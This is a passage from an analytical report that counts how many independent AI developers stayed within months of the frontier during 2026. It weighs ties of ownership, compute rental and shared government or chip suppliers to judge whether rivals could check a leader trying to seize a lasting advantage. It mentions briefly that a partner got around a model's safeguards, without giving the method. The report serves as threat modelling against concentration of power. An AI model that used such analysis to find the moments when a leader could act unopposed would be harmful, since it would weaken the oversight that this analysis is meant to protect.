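| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
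| Alibaba, Qwen 3.6 Max | 150.2 | 147.0–159.1 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 147.6–157.1 | 9.4 | 8.1 |

Three of the seven are within three months, four within six and all seven within nine. A rate of 13 points a year gives the same counts. Using release dates instead gives two, four and six. Anthropic then falls just outside three months, and GLM-5.1 falls outside nine because it scored just under GPT-5, which was almost ten months old.

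These counts are much less certain than they appear because each score has an interval around it. If GPT-5.5 Pro's score is exactly right and every other model's true score is at the bottom of its interval, the counts fall to one, three and four. If the other models' true scores are at the top of their intervals instead, all seven are within three months.

That test is too strict, because the errors are partly shared. Epoch fixes GPT-5 at 150 by definition, yet its interval in the May data ran from 146.4 to 157.6. Much of that width therefore probably came from movement of the whole scale, which shifts all the models together without changing the gaps between them. In the September table, GPT-5 has no interval, and GPT-5.5 Pro's is half as wide as before.

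### The same count in September

By 1 September most of the developers had released better models. Anthropic led at 162.5 with Claude Fable 5, followed by OpenAI at 161.7 with GPT-5.5 Pro. Moonshot (157.3), Google (157.1), Alibaba (156.4) and xAI (156.2) were four to six months behind. DeepSeek and Meta, both at 155.2, missed the six-month line by 0.3 points, or about eight days of progress at the frontier. Z.ai was inside the nine-month line by 0.04 points.

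| Cutoff | Seven models, May scores | The same seven models, September scores | All developers, 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 (1–7) | 1 | 2 (1–4) |
| 6 months | 4 (3–7) | 2 | 6 (2–8) |
| 9 months | 7 (4–7) | 4 | 9 (8–9) |

The ranges in brackets put all the followers at the bottom or the top of their intervals, with the leader's score fixed.

The middle column is the most worrying because the models are the same as in May and only Epoch's refitting has changed their scores. GPT-5.5 Pro gained 2.4 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 2.0 and Muse Spark lost 2.6. These changes cut the six-month count from four to two. Counts from different dates should therefore come from the same edition of the index, as should lags.

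Some developers have no usable score. Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks to score a model. Xiaomi and ByteDance, which develops the Doubao models, are missing from the September table. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a copy of Artificial Analysis's ranking for 7 June, put Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro above the best models from xAI and DeepSeek. The latest scored models from Amazon and Microsoft date from December 2024. The true nine-month count could therefore be ten or eleven.

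The choice of index affects which developers fall inside the line, as well as how many. On 4 September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among developers, followed by SpaceXAI (which makes the Grok models that Epoch lists under xAI), Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. Epoch's scores from three days earlier put Google fourth and Meta eighth. Artificial Analysis had also tested Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which were missing from Epoch's table, so the September count was already slightly out of date when Epoch published it.

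### How far the lags swing

Whenever the leader releases a better model, every other developer falls further behind that day. A follower then catches up in one jump, sometimes months later. The next table gives each developer's smallest and largest lag over the previous year, calculated from the September scores at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Smallest lag (months) | Largest lag (months) | 1 September 2026 (months) |
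|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| xAI | 2.6 | 8.9 | 5.4 |
| Moonshot | 3.6 | 9.8 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek | 4.3 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Alibaba | 4.5 | 10.6 | 5.2 |
| Meta | 5.1 | 21.9 | 6.3 |
| Z.ai (from 30 September 2025) | 6.6 | 11.8 | 9.0 |

Meta is the extreme case. Its best model had been Llama 4 Maverick for a year, and it went from 22 months behind the frontier to 5 months behind on the day it released Muse Spark. Only OpenAI stayed within three months of the frontier all year.

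These swings make a count on any single day unreliable. The six-month count was seven for twelve days in November 2025. It was two from 23 April to 16 July 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and was back to six by 13 August. It averaged 4.0 over the whole year. The three-month count averaged 2.0 and ranged from one to three, and the nine-month count averaged 7.1 and ranged from five to nine.

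An average is the better guide to how many developers can generally keep up. Google was outside the six-month line for most of the spring and summer, but the September table lists only smaller Google models after February's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the company may well have had a stronger model in development. The lowest count is also worth reporting alongside the average, because a leader that wanted to act alone would need only one period when the count was that low, and the one in 2026 lasted twelve weeks.

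First place changes hands less often than the list of record-setting models suggests. GPT-4 led for 352 days. None of the next 17 models to take the lead, through June 2026, held it for more than 98 days, and Epoch AI puts the median lead at about seven weeks. Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change, so some leads would be longer under a stricter test.

Often, though, the new leading model came from the same company as the old one. On the September scores, the lead passed between companies only five times from 12 September 2024 to 1 September 2026. OpenAI held it for 596 of those 719 days, despite the seven-week median for individual models. Google held it twice, for 16 and 23 days.

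### Which cutoff to use

The three-month cutoff of 3.5 points is too narrow to give a reliable count. It is narrower than the interval around any leading model's score, so the count will often change because of measurement error alone. The nine-month count looks most stable, since the September intervals are consistent with only eight or nine developers, but it may include developers that are too weak to matter.

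Take a test with the same slope as ARC-AGI and a difficulty halfway between the leader and a follower. The ECI formula then gives these expected scores for a follower right on the line:

| Follower's lag | Follower's score | Leader's score | Leader's odds relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 41 percent | 59 percent | 2 times |
| 6 months | 32 percent | 68 percent | 4 times |
| 9 months | 25 percent | 75 percent | 9 times |

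Whether a rival with a quarter of the leader's odds can still get in its way depends on the contest. A defender may only need to keep its own systems running, while an attacker has to find a way in. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind on the September scores, yet in the British and American government cyber tests it did far worse than the best models. Even a six-month cutoff may therefore be too loose for a contest in cyberspace.

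The cutoff also depends on how quickly the leader's move would become permanent. Transformer argues that a seven-month American lead is valuable because it gives the government and companies time to strengthen their defences before others have the same capabilities. A leader with worse intentions would have the same seven months to act. A developer half a year behind would be too late if the leader could disable its rivals' systems within weeks, but entrenchment through laws, contracts and control of infrastructure would probably take years.

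Six months is a reasonable main cutoff for checking a leader. The nine-month count is more relevant to undoing a slow move afterwards, and the three-month count is an early warning. Choosing a cutoff means judging whether it is worse to count a developer that could not help, which gives false reassurance, or to leave out one that could, which gives a false alarm. If the harm might be irreversible, false reassurance is worse, which is a reason to set a tighter cutoff than one based on the statistics alone.

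The line should also have a limit in points, because the pace of progress may change. If AI research sped up until the frontier gained 28 points a year, a six-month cutoff would admit developers 14 points behind. On the same kind of test, the leader's odds would be about 19 times theirs. Keeping the limit at seven points would cut the allowed lag to three months.

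## Deciding whether ownership, money or rented compute ties two developers together

Six developers were within six months of the frontier on 1 September 2026, but some supply or partly own others. Google holds shares in Anthropic, provides many of its chips and guarantees some of the debt for its data centres. Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX, which competes with it through the former xAI. A developer in Anthropic's position may be unable to oppose its supplier even if its model is good enough.

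### A working test of independence

Developer B is independent of developer A if A cannot direct what B does, read B's plans, or cut off something that B could not replace in time. If A directs B, B is no check on A. If A can read B's plans, it can prepare for them. The threat of a cut-off may be enough to stop B from challenging A, even if A never carries it out.

How long B needs to replace lost compute depends on how much of it A supplied and how quickly B's other suppliers are expanding. If A provides a fraction s of B's compute, and the rest grows by a factor g each year, B returns to its old level after this many years:

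t = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(g)

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a developer that lost a quarter of its compute would be set back two and a half months. Losing half would set it back six months, and losing three quarters would set it back a year.

These are best cases because they assume the other suppliers deliver on schedule and B's software runs equally well on their chips. A large new order takes longer. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that investors have committed $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips for Anthropic's use. They will release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives.

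Three months is a reasonable limit for the delay because it would put a developer already three months behind at the six-month cutoff. Two developers count as merged if one can direct the other. They count as linked if losing the other's money or compute would delay one of them by more than three months, or if one has a contractual right to consult the other on its major decisions. Otherwise they count as separate.

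### What each kind of tie allows

Much of the evidence on these contracts comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study from the US Federal Trade Commission. It covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The staff used compulsory orders to obtain internal documents, which run to September 2024. They left out most names to protect trade secrets, so many findings refer only to "at least one" unnamed partnership.

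A company with voting control of another can direct it, and usually has the other two powers as well. The clearest case is xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The takeover didn't change the number of frontier developers, because SpaceX had no frontier model of its own, but SpaceX now decides who uses xAI's chips.

A minority stake gives A much less control over B. By January 2025 Microsoft had invested about $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, so neither company can outvote Anthropic's other owners however much it invests. A stake becomes a serious tie when B needs A's next investment to survive. The replacement time is then how long B would need to find other investors.

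Board rights mainly help A learn B's plans. Microsoft had an observer on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. A company can also learn a great deal without a board seat. At least one of the partnerships entitled the cloud company's executives to consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.

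A backer may learn even more through ordinary commercial terms. One cloud company received its partner's weekly revenue trends, and one described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs. More than one partnership gave the cloud company access to some of the developer's core technology. At least one let employees of one company work inside the other, and at least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. A backer with this much information would have a good idea of what the developer could do and when.

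A revenue share gives A none of the three powers, but it makes A less willing to stop B, because A would lose its income from B's sales. The FTC staff cite a reported cap of $92 billion on Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits. The prospect of profits on that scale would give Microsoft a strong reason to keep OpenAI in business.

Exclusive cloud contracts are the strongest tie short of ownership, because they let the provider cut off a developer that has no other supplier in place. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud provider from 2019 to January 2025. FTC staff also found at least one contract that stopped the developer from releasing a model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. Under such a contract, the partner learns of every release beforehand and may be able to delay it.

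Developers often promise to spend much of an investment on the investor's cloud. Anthropic committed to spending at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and at least $3 billion on Google's. In effect, the developer receives part of the investment as computing time on the investor's machines and cannot use that part to build up another supplier.

Replacing an investor that also supplies chips takes even longer, because software tuned for one chip needs work before it runs well on another. Anthropic helps Amazon design its Trainium chips and also uses Google's TPUs. The FTC staff warned that such technical barriers, together with contract terms, could make it harder for developers to change clouds. Anthropic reduces this risk by also using Nvidia chips, so no single chip design is indispensable to it.

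### What competition law counts as control

Competition authorities face a similar problem when they decide whether two companies have in effect merged. The test in EU merger law is decisive influence, the possibility of determining or blocking another company's strategic decisions. British law also covers weaker ties, and has three levels of control. The highest is legal control, which means a controlling interest. Next is de facto control, the ability to determine a company's policy without a controlling interest. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect policy, for instance by vetoing proposals. Moving up from one level to the next can itself count as a merger, according to *Open and shut*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes.

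Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) holds that a contract to supply compute can give the supplier material influence over a developer if it makes the developer so dependent that the supplier can affect its commercial policy. The CMA set out this test in a case about Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA repeated the approach in both of its Anthropic cases.

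The CMA's most detailed case is *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), which began with the events of November 2023. On 17 November the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Microsoft less than an hour before announcing it publicly. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him, and Microsoft said it would hire anyone who wanted to come. On 21 November OpenAI announced Altman's return.

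The CMA concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's executives and staff were also important. Microsoft had been unable to prevent Altman's dismissal, but it helped reverse it in four days without holding a board seat. This suggests that formal rights alone are a poor guide to influence.

On compute, the CMA found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI. It also saw evidence that Microsoft's position affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft lacked even material influence. In a later submission, it described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used it.

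In January 2025, shortly before the CMA's decision, the contract changed to give Microsoft only a right of first refusal on most new compute, so OpenAI could buy from others whatever Microsoft did not supply. OpenAI could also build extra capacity, mainly for research and training. It had already raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and obtained a $4.4 billion credit line from banks. The CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its policy.

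The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google, which Alphabet owns, did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board rights in Anthropic, and its supply contracts were not exclusive. It had a right to consult Anthropic's management on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights and did not necessarily want the same things. Internal documents showed a lot of contact between the companies, most of it technical.

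The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) does not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The CMA closed the case because Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies together had less than a quarter of any relevant UK market.

None of these decisions shows that a developer is independent. In the Microsoft case, the CMA asked whether Microsoft's control had increased, because it was too late to review the influence Microsoft had held since 2019. The legal tests also concern behaviour in the market, and a developer that sets its own prices and chooses its own products might still be unable to defy its main supplier. A strong tie could therefore exist even where the CMA found "no merger".

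Article 19 (2024), a free-expression campaign group, took a harsher view in a submission to the CMA, arguing that large technology companies had designed their partnerships to bring start-ups under their control while avoiding scrutiny. The Microsoft decision supports the claim about influence, though the later changes to the contract show that a start-up can also negotiate its way out of that influence. The Google decision counts against the claim, but it was made in 2024, before the large chip orders and debt guarantees that now connect Google and Anthropic.

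### The ties in late 2026

OpenAI now depends less on Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), it had added Google and Amazon as cloud suppliers by February 2026. It also has the Stargate data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX. In January 2025, Microsoft kept exclusive rights to host the kind of access to OpenAI's models that Amazon's Bedrock service now sells. When the CMA reported, Microsoft was still OpenAI's largest investor and had a broad licence to its technology. Later funding may have changed the shareholdings at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

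Anthropic has several suppliers too, but it relies heavily on two of its investors. Amazon's Project Rainier site in Indiana held about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at the end of 2025, around 42 percent of Anthropic's estimated total of 1.19 million. If Amazon had switched off that site, Anthropic would have needed nearly five months to replace the lost compute at a fourfold growth rate. Amazon also rents capacity to Anthropic at other sites.

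Google supplies Anthropic with chips and has promised to support some of the data-centre leases for Anthropic's expansion. Five sites with a combined capacity of 1.43 gigawatts are being financed with about $15.2 billion of debt. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the sites and provide their capacity to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google will cover part of the lenders' losses. The CMA did not have to consider this tie in 2024.

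The most unusual tie is Anthropic's rental of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI built for its own models. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year to rent the whole site, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Colossus 1 has about half the compute that SpaceX's AI division was using at the end of 2025, although SpaceX plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

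Estimates of how far losing this rental would set Anthropic back depend on whether they use the rental's share of spending or its share of compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. A rental of $15 billion would be up to 38 percent of that, and losing 38 percent of its compute would set Anthropic back about four months. But Anthropic may be paying well above the usual price, in which case the rental's share of its compute is smaller. If Anthropic's compute quadruples during 2026, Colossus 1 will provide only about 6 percent of the total by December, and losing it would set Anthropic back less than three weeks. The notice period also matters, because with several months' warning Anthropic could look for another site.

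Google also rents capacity from SpaceX, but it owned roughly five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and could easily do without the rented capacity. Meta, which owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, began renting from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave in late 2025. Neither company's rentals give a rival much power over it.

### Whether mutual dependence protects the weaker side

SpaceX would lose up to $15 billion a year by cutting off Anthropic's compute, and Amazon and Google would lose a major customer and damage their own investments. These losses make a cut-off over an ordinary commercial dispute unlikely. They offer much less protection when one side is trying to gain a lasting advantage, because a position that nobody can challenge would be worth far more than a year's rent.

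A break would also hurt the two sides unequally, because the tenant could lose its ability to compete. One cloud company in the FTC study reasoned that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the capacity or use it internally. Reselling should be even easier in 2026, when the price of an hour on an AI chip has risen by about 30 percent. The tenant would have to look for new capacity in the same tight market.

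Mutual dependence also gives each company a reason not to oppose the other, since Anthropic would risk its compute and Google its investment and sales. The tie may therefore prevent justified interventions as well as petty conflicts.

But a supplier's power to cut off a customer can also be a check. If Anthropic did something harmful, Amazon, Google and SpaceX could withhold much of the hardware it needs, which is more than an unconnected rival could do. The tie may therefore make the supplier a stronger check on the customer, even though it makes the customer a weaker check on the supplier. Whether the count should include a linked rival depends on which of the two is causing harm.

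### What a financial bust could do

Developers that are separate today may not stay separate if money becomes scarce. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals after a crash like those of the railway era, unless regulators act first. Blakeley (2026), in *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Big Tech Will Be Scarier Than Ever*, also expects the largest technology companies to benefit from the concentration of power that follows. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that the big cloud companies can survive short-term losses that smaller ones cannot, which is part of the reason they would benefit.

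Anthropic's financing shows how another company might come to absorb it. Suppose Anthropic's revenue collapsed and it stopped paying Fluidstack, which then stopped paying rent at Lake Mariner, one of the five sites. Google could pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay to end it. If Anthropic defaulted on the separate $34.5 billion chip deal, Broadcom, which helps supply Google's chips, could take over the lease on the chips or have them sold. Anthropic would still own its models but might have too little hardware to run them, and a company with spare hardware would be in a strong position to buy Anthropic.

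A company could buy a developer without a conventional merger. In March 2024 Microsoft acquired certain assets of the AI developer Inflection and hired some of its employees. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that Microsoft had the rights, people and computing power to continue OpenAI's work itself if OpenAI disappeared. At least some companies in the FTC study recognised that a cloud company might buy its partner outright, though others were less keen.

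*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) argues that control over compute, data, models and distribution already lets large technology companies pick winners and losers. That power would grow in a bust, because a cloud company could decide which struggling customers to keep. Regulators might not stop it. The FTC staff report made no finding on whether the partnerships were legal, and Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the report's importance as uncertain under the Trump administration.

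Recent finances make an early bust at Anthropic look less likely. Its annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Investors also lent $4.5 billion of the chip money without Broadcom's guarantee, although they charged 8.5 percent interest, against 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed debt. A general crash would hurt the cloud companies too, because investment in AI now takes most of their operating profits.

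The effect of an acquisition on the count would depend on the buyer. If Google acquired Anthropic, the number of frontier developers would fall by one, but if Microsoft acquired OpenAI, it would stay the same, because Microsoft has no frontier model of its own. The two leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all their compute, so a bust would threaten them before it threatened Google or Meta.

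### Classing the pairs

The table applies the test to the five American frontier developers and their closest partners. If Anthropic made the harmful move, both Google and SpaceX could oppose it, and the September six-month count would stay at six. If Google made it, Anthropic might not oppose it, and the count would fall to five. Treating Google, Anthropic and SpaceX as one bloc gives a cautious minimum of four. The Chinese developers need the same check. For example, Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, and if that investment ties them together, the minimum falls to three.

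| Pair | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| xAI and SpaceX | Merged | SpaceX owns xAI and can direct it |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Linked | The CMA found a high degree of material influence in 2025; OpenAI has since added other clouds |
| Anthropic and Amazon | Linked | One Amazon site provided about 42 percent of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025; Amazon also has consultation rights |
| Anthropic and Google | Linked | Google supplies chips, supports data-centre leases, holds shares and has consultation rights |
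| Anthropic and SpaceX | Linked, but borderline | Losing the rental could cost Anthropic anything from under three weeks to about four months |
| OpenAI and Google | Separate | Google is one of several clouds that OpenAI uses |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Separate | Neither supplies the other, though both rent from Amazon and Google |
| Google and SpaceX | Separate | Google could replace what it rents from its own chips |
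| Google and Meta | Separate | Meta rents from Google but owns a large fleet |
| OpenAI and SpaceX | Separate | No known stake or rental |
| Meta and each of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX | Separate | No known stake or rental |

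## Checking for a shared government, supplier or source model

OpenAI and Google have different owners, and neither relies on the other for most of its compute, so they count as separate companies. They can still fail together because both answer to the US government, both use chips from the same Taiwanese manufacturer, and their models may make the same mistakes. Shareholder lists and cloud contracts don't show these connections.

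### The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

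The department probably relied on the Export Administration Regulations, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. These rules cover technology as well as goods, and count showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The department can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter, and had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

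The legal basis is weaker for a model that runs on Anthropic's own servers, because users never receive the weights and it is unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law did not cover it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog adds that the letter targeted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled information in their outputs.

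David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a dangerous way around Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. S&P Global reported that a senior Commerce official told lawmakers the order rested on the government's own evaluation, not on a phone call. If Amazon did report the problem, one of Anthropic's main suppliers helped bring about a government order against it.

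The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The controls lasted less than three weeks, but they fell within the twelve weeks of 2026 when only OpenAI and Anthropic were within six months of the frontier. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers that the administration had approved, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. So for a few days the US government controlled outside access to the newest models of both developers.

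Both companies kept their model weights and could presumably still use the models internally, although Anthropic had to exclude its foreign staff. A longer ban on foreign staff could have slowed Anthropic's research considerably. Rozenshtein notes that American AI companies depend heavily on foreign researchers, and that the ban might have shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

### What a government can and cannot compel

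A government can stop a developer much more easily than it can make one build something. The clearest evidence is an earlier dispute over Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

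According to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the government can certainly use the Act to have its orders for an existing product filled first. It may also be able to force a company to accept a contract and to decide how the company allocates its services, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the 1950s. It is unclear whether the government could make Anthropic drop the contractual limits on Claude, because the government would call the result the same product on new terms and Anthropic would call it a product it has never sold.

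Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety restrictions would be harder to justify. The retrained model would look like a new product, and the order might violate the company's freedom of speech. In the closest precedent, a judge refused to make Apple help unlock an iPhone, though the government was relying on a weaker law. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let the government's power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act expire in 1953.

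The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* notes that most of the Defense Production Act's remaining powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) shows that the administration was still directing money under the Act in October, but that doesn't prove that the powers to compel companies were still in force.

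The administration dropped the threat within days and instead declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. In August a federal judge in California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government on a parallel designation under a different law. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

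Anthropic stayed at the frontier after losing the Pentagon as a customer. It led the ECI on 1 September, about six months after the designation, and still kept its two restrictions when the appeals court ruled. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. American developers can therefore respond differently to the same government, and one that refuses its terms can survive, at least when the government wants its cooperation and is not trying to shut it down.

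A government can also get more by asking than its formal powers suggest, and after the letter to Anthropic, developers had good reason to treat a request as an order. In June President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out a mandatory licence, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A month later two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House was deciding which companies got access to the newest models. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which republished the story.

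The Chinese government has focused on what leaves the country. In July it met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would cover models run on servers abroad but not online access to models run in China, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would ban exports of the core technology behind models trained on sensitive national data, and behind AI agents used in defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

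A separate registration rule took effect the same day. DeepSeek and the Chinese developer MiniMax cleared it within a week (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*), so Beijing is not closing off open-weight releases for now. But Beijing can hold back future releases, and doing so would leave other countries with fewer strong models that nobody can switch off.

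### When to count states

Counting states instead of companies shrinks the September count sharply.

| Cutoff | Developers | American | Chinese | States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 months | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 months | 9 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Which count to use depends on whether the government would support the company. If a company acts against its government's wishes, the government and the country's other companies are all still potential checks, so the company count is the right one. If the government directs or supports the move, it can order domestic rivals to stay out, and only developers in other countries are likely to remain free to respond.

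In the earlier illustration, each of four rivals had to meet five conditions, and had an 80 percent chance of meeting each one. If they failed independently, the chance that at least one would act was about 80 percent. Now suppose one of the five conditions is permission from a government that all four share. The chance falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.59⁴), or 70 percent, where 0.59 is the chance that a rival with permission still fails. If two rivals answer to one government and two to another, the chance is 77 percent.

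A shared government reduces protection only slightly as long as it will probably let its companies act. If it sides with the leader and blocks the leader's two domestic rivals, only the two foreign rivals are left, and the chance that any rival checks the leader drops to 52 percent. With no foreign rivals, it drops to zero.

A count of zero is probably too pessimistic for a country with working courts, as Anthropic's resistance suggests. But a court may take months, while the Commerce Department needed only an evening. The state count is therefore safer for judging a fast move with government support. That count was one from 23 April to 16 July 2026, when the only two developers inside the six-month line were American.

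Government ownership would make AI companies less independent of one another. Trump has suggested that the United States could take stakes in leading AI companies. A single shareholder with a say in several developers could influence all of them without issuing an order.

### Chips that everyone needs

Three companies hold especially strong positions in the supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs more of the world's AI chips than any other company but has no factories of its own. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's most advanced chips and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. To print the finest patterns on these chips, TSMC needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

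A chokepoint gives someone power over a particular developer only if they can cut off that developer and keep supplying the others. If an earthquake stopped TSMC's factories, all the American developers would lose their supply of new chips at once. Their existing chips would keep running, and the developers' ranking would probably change little. The three companies differ in how precisely they could target a cut-off.

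| Company | What it controls | Whom it could single out |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chip designs and the software that goes with them | One developer or cloud company |
| TSMC | Manufacture of most advanced AI chips | One chip designer |
| ASML | Machines for making the most advanced chips | One chipmaker, or all the chipmakers in a country |

ASML could not cut off Anthropic without also cutting off OpenAI, because both use chips made by TSMC. Nvidia could refuse to sell to one developer, but that developer could still rent Nvidia chips from a cloud company. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to keep many customers in business, since a single dominant buyer could force down its prices.

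The most important selective cut-offs so far have come from governments. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has withheld permission to sell ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, and TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020 because of new American rules. These measures separate Chinese developers from American ones but do not give one American developer power over another. This is another reason to report the state count.

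*The Fable Fiasco*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, argues that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint. The order against Fable 5 suggests this claim is too strong, because a company can switch off a closed model on its own servers in hours. The argument holds for open weights, which leave no central point of control after release.

A chip cut-off works much more slowly than an order to disable a model, because the target keeps the chips it has. If its rivals' compute triples every year, for example, the target's compute relative to theirs falls to about 58 percent of its starting level in six months and to a third in a year. This decline is too slow to stop a response already under way, but it could keep a follower from ever catching up.

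Google and Huawei are partial exceptions. Google owned the most AI compute at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to TPUs, the chips Google designs itself. Nvidia therefore has little power over Google, though TSMC still has power over it. Meta and Microsoft have much smaller chip programmes than Google and Amazon.

Huawei also designs its own chips, and factories in China can make them without TSMC. A Chinese developer that relied on these chips would be harder for Washington to cut off, but the factories lack ASML's best machines, which limits the quality and number of chips they can make. The developer would also depend more on Beijing. Huawei's chips therefore strengthen the case for including China in the state count more than the case for treating Chinese developers as independent of one another.

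### Whether a follower learns from the leader's models

A developer can distil a stronger model by sending it many prompts, collecting the answers, and training its own model to give similar ones. It can also use the stronger model to grade the weaker one's attempts. Neither method requires the stronger model's weights, so a developer that is behind can benefit from a publicly available model even if its weights are private.

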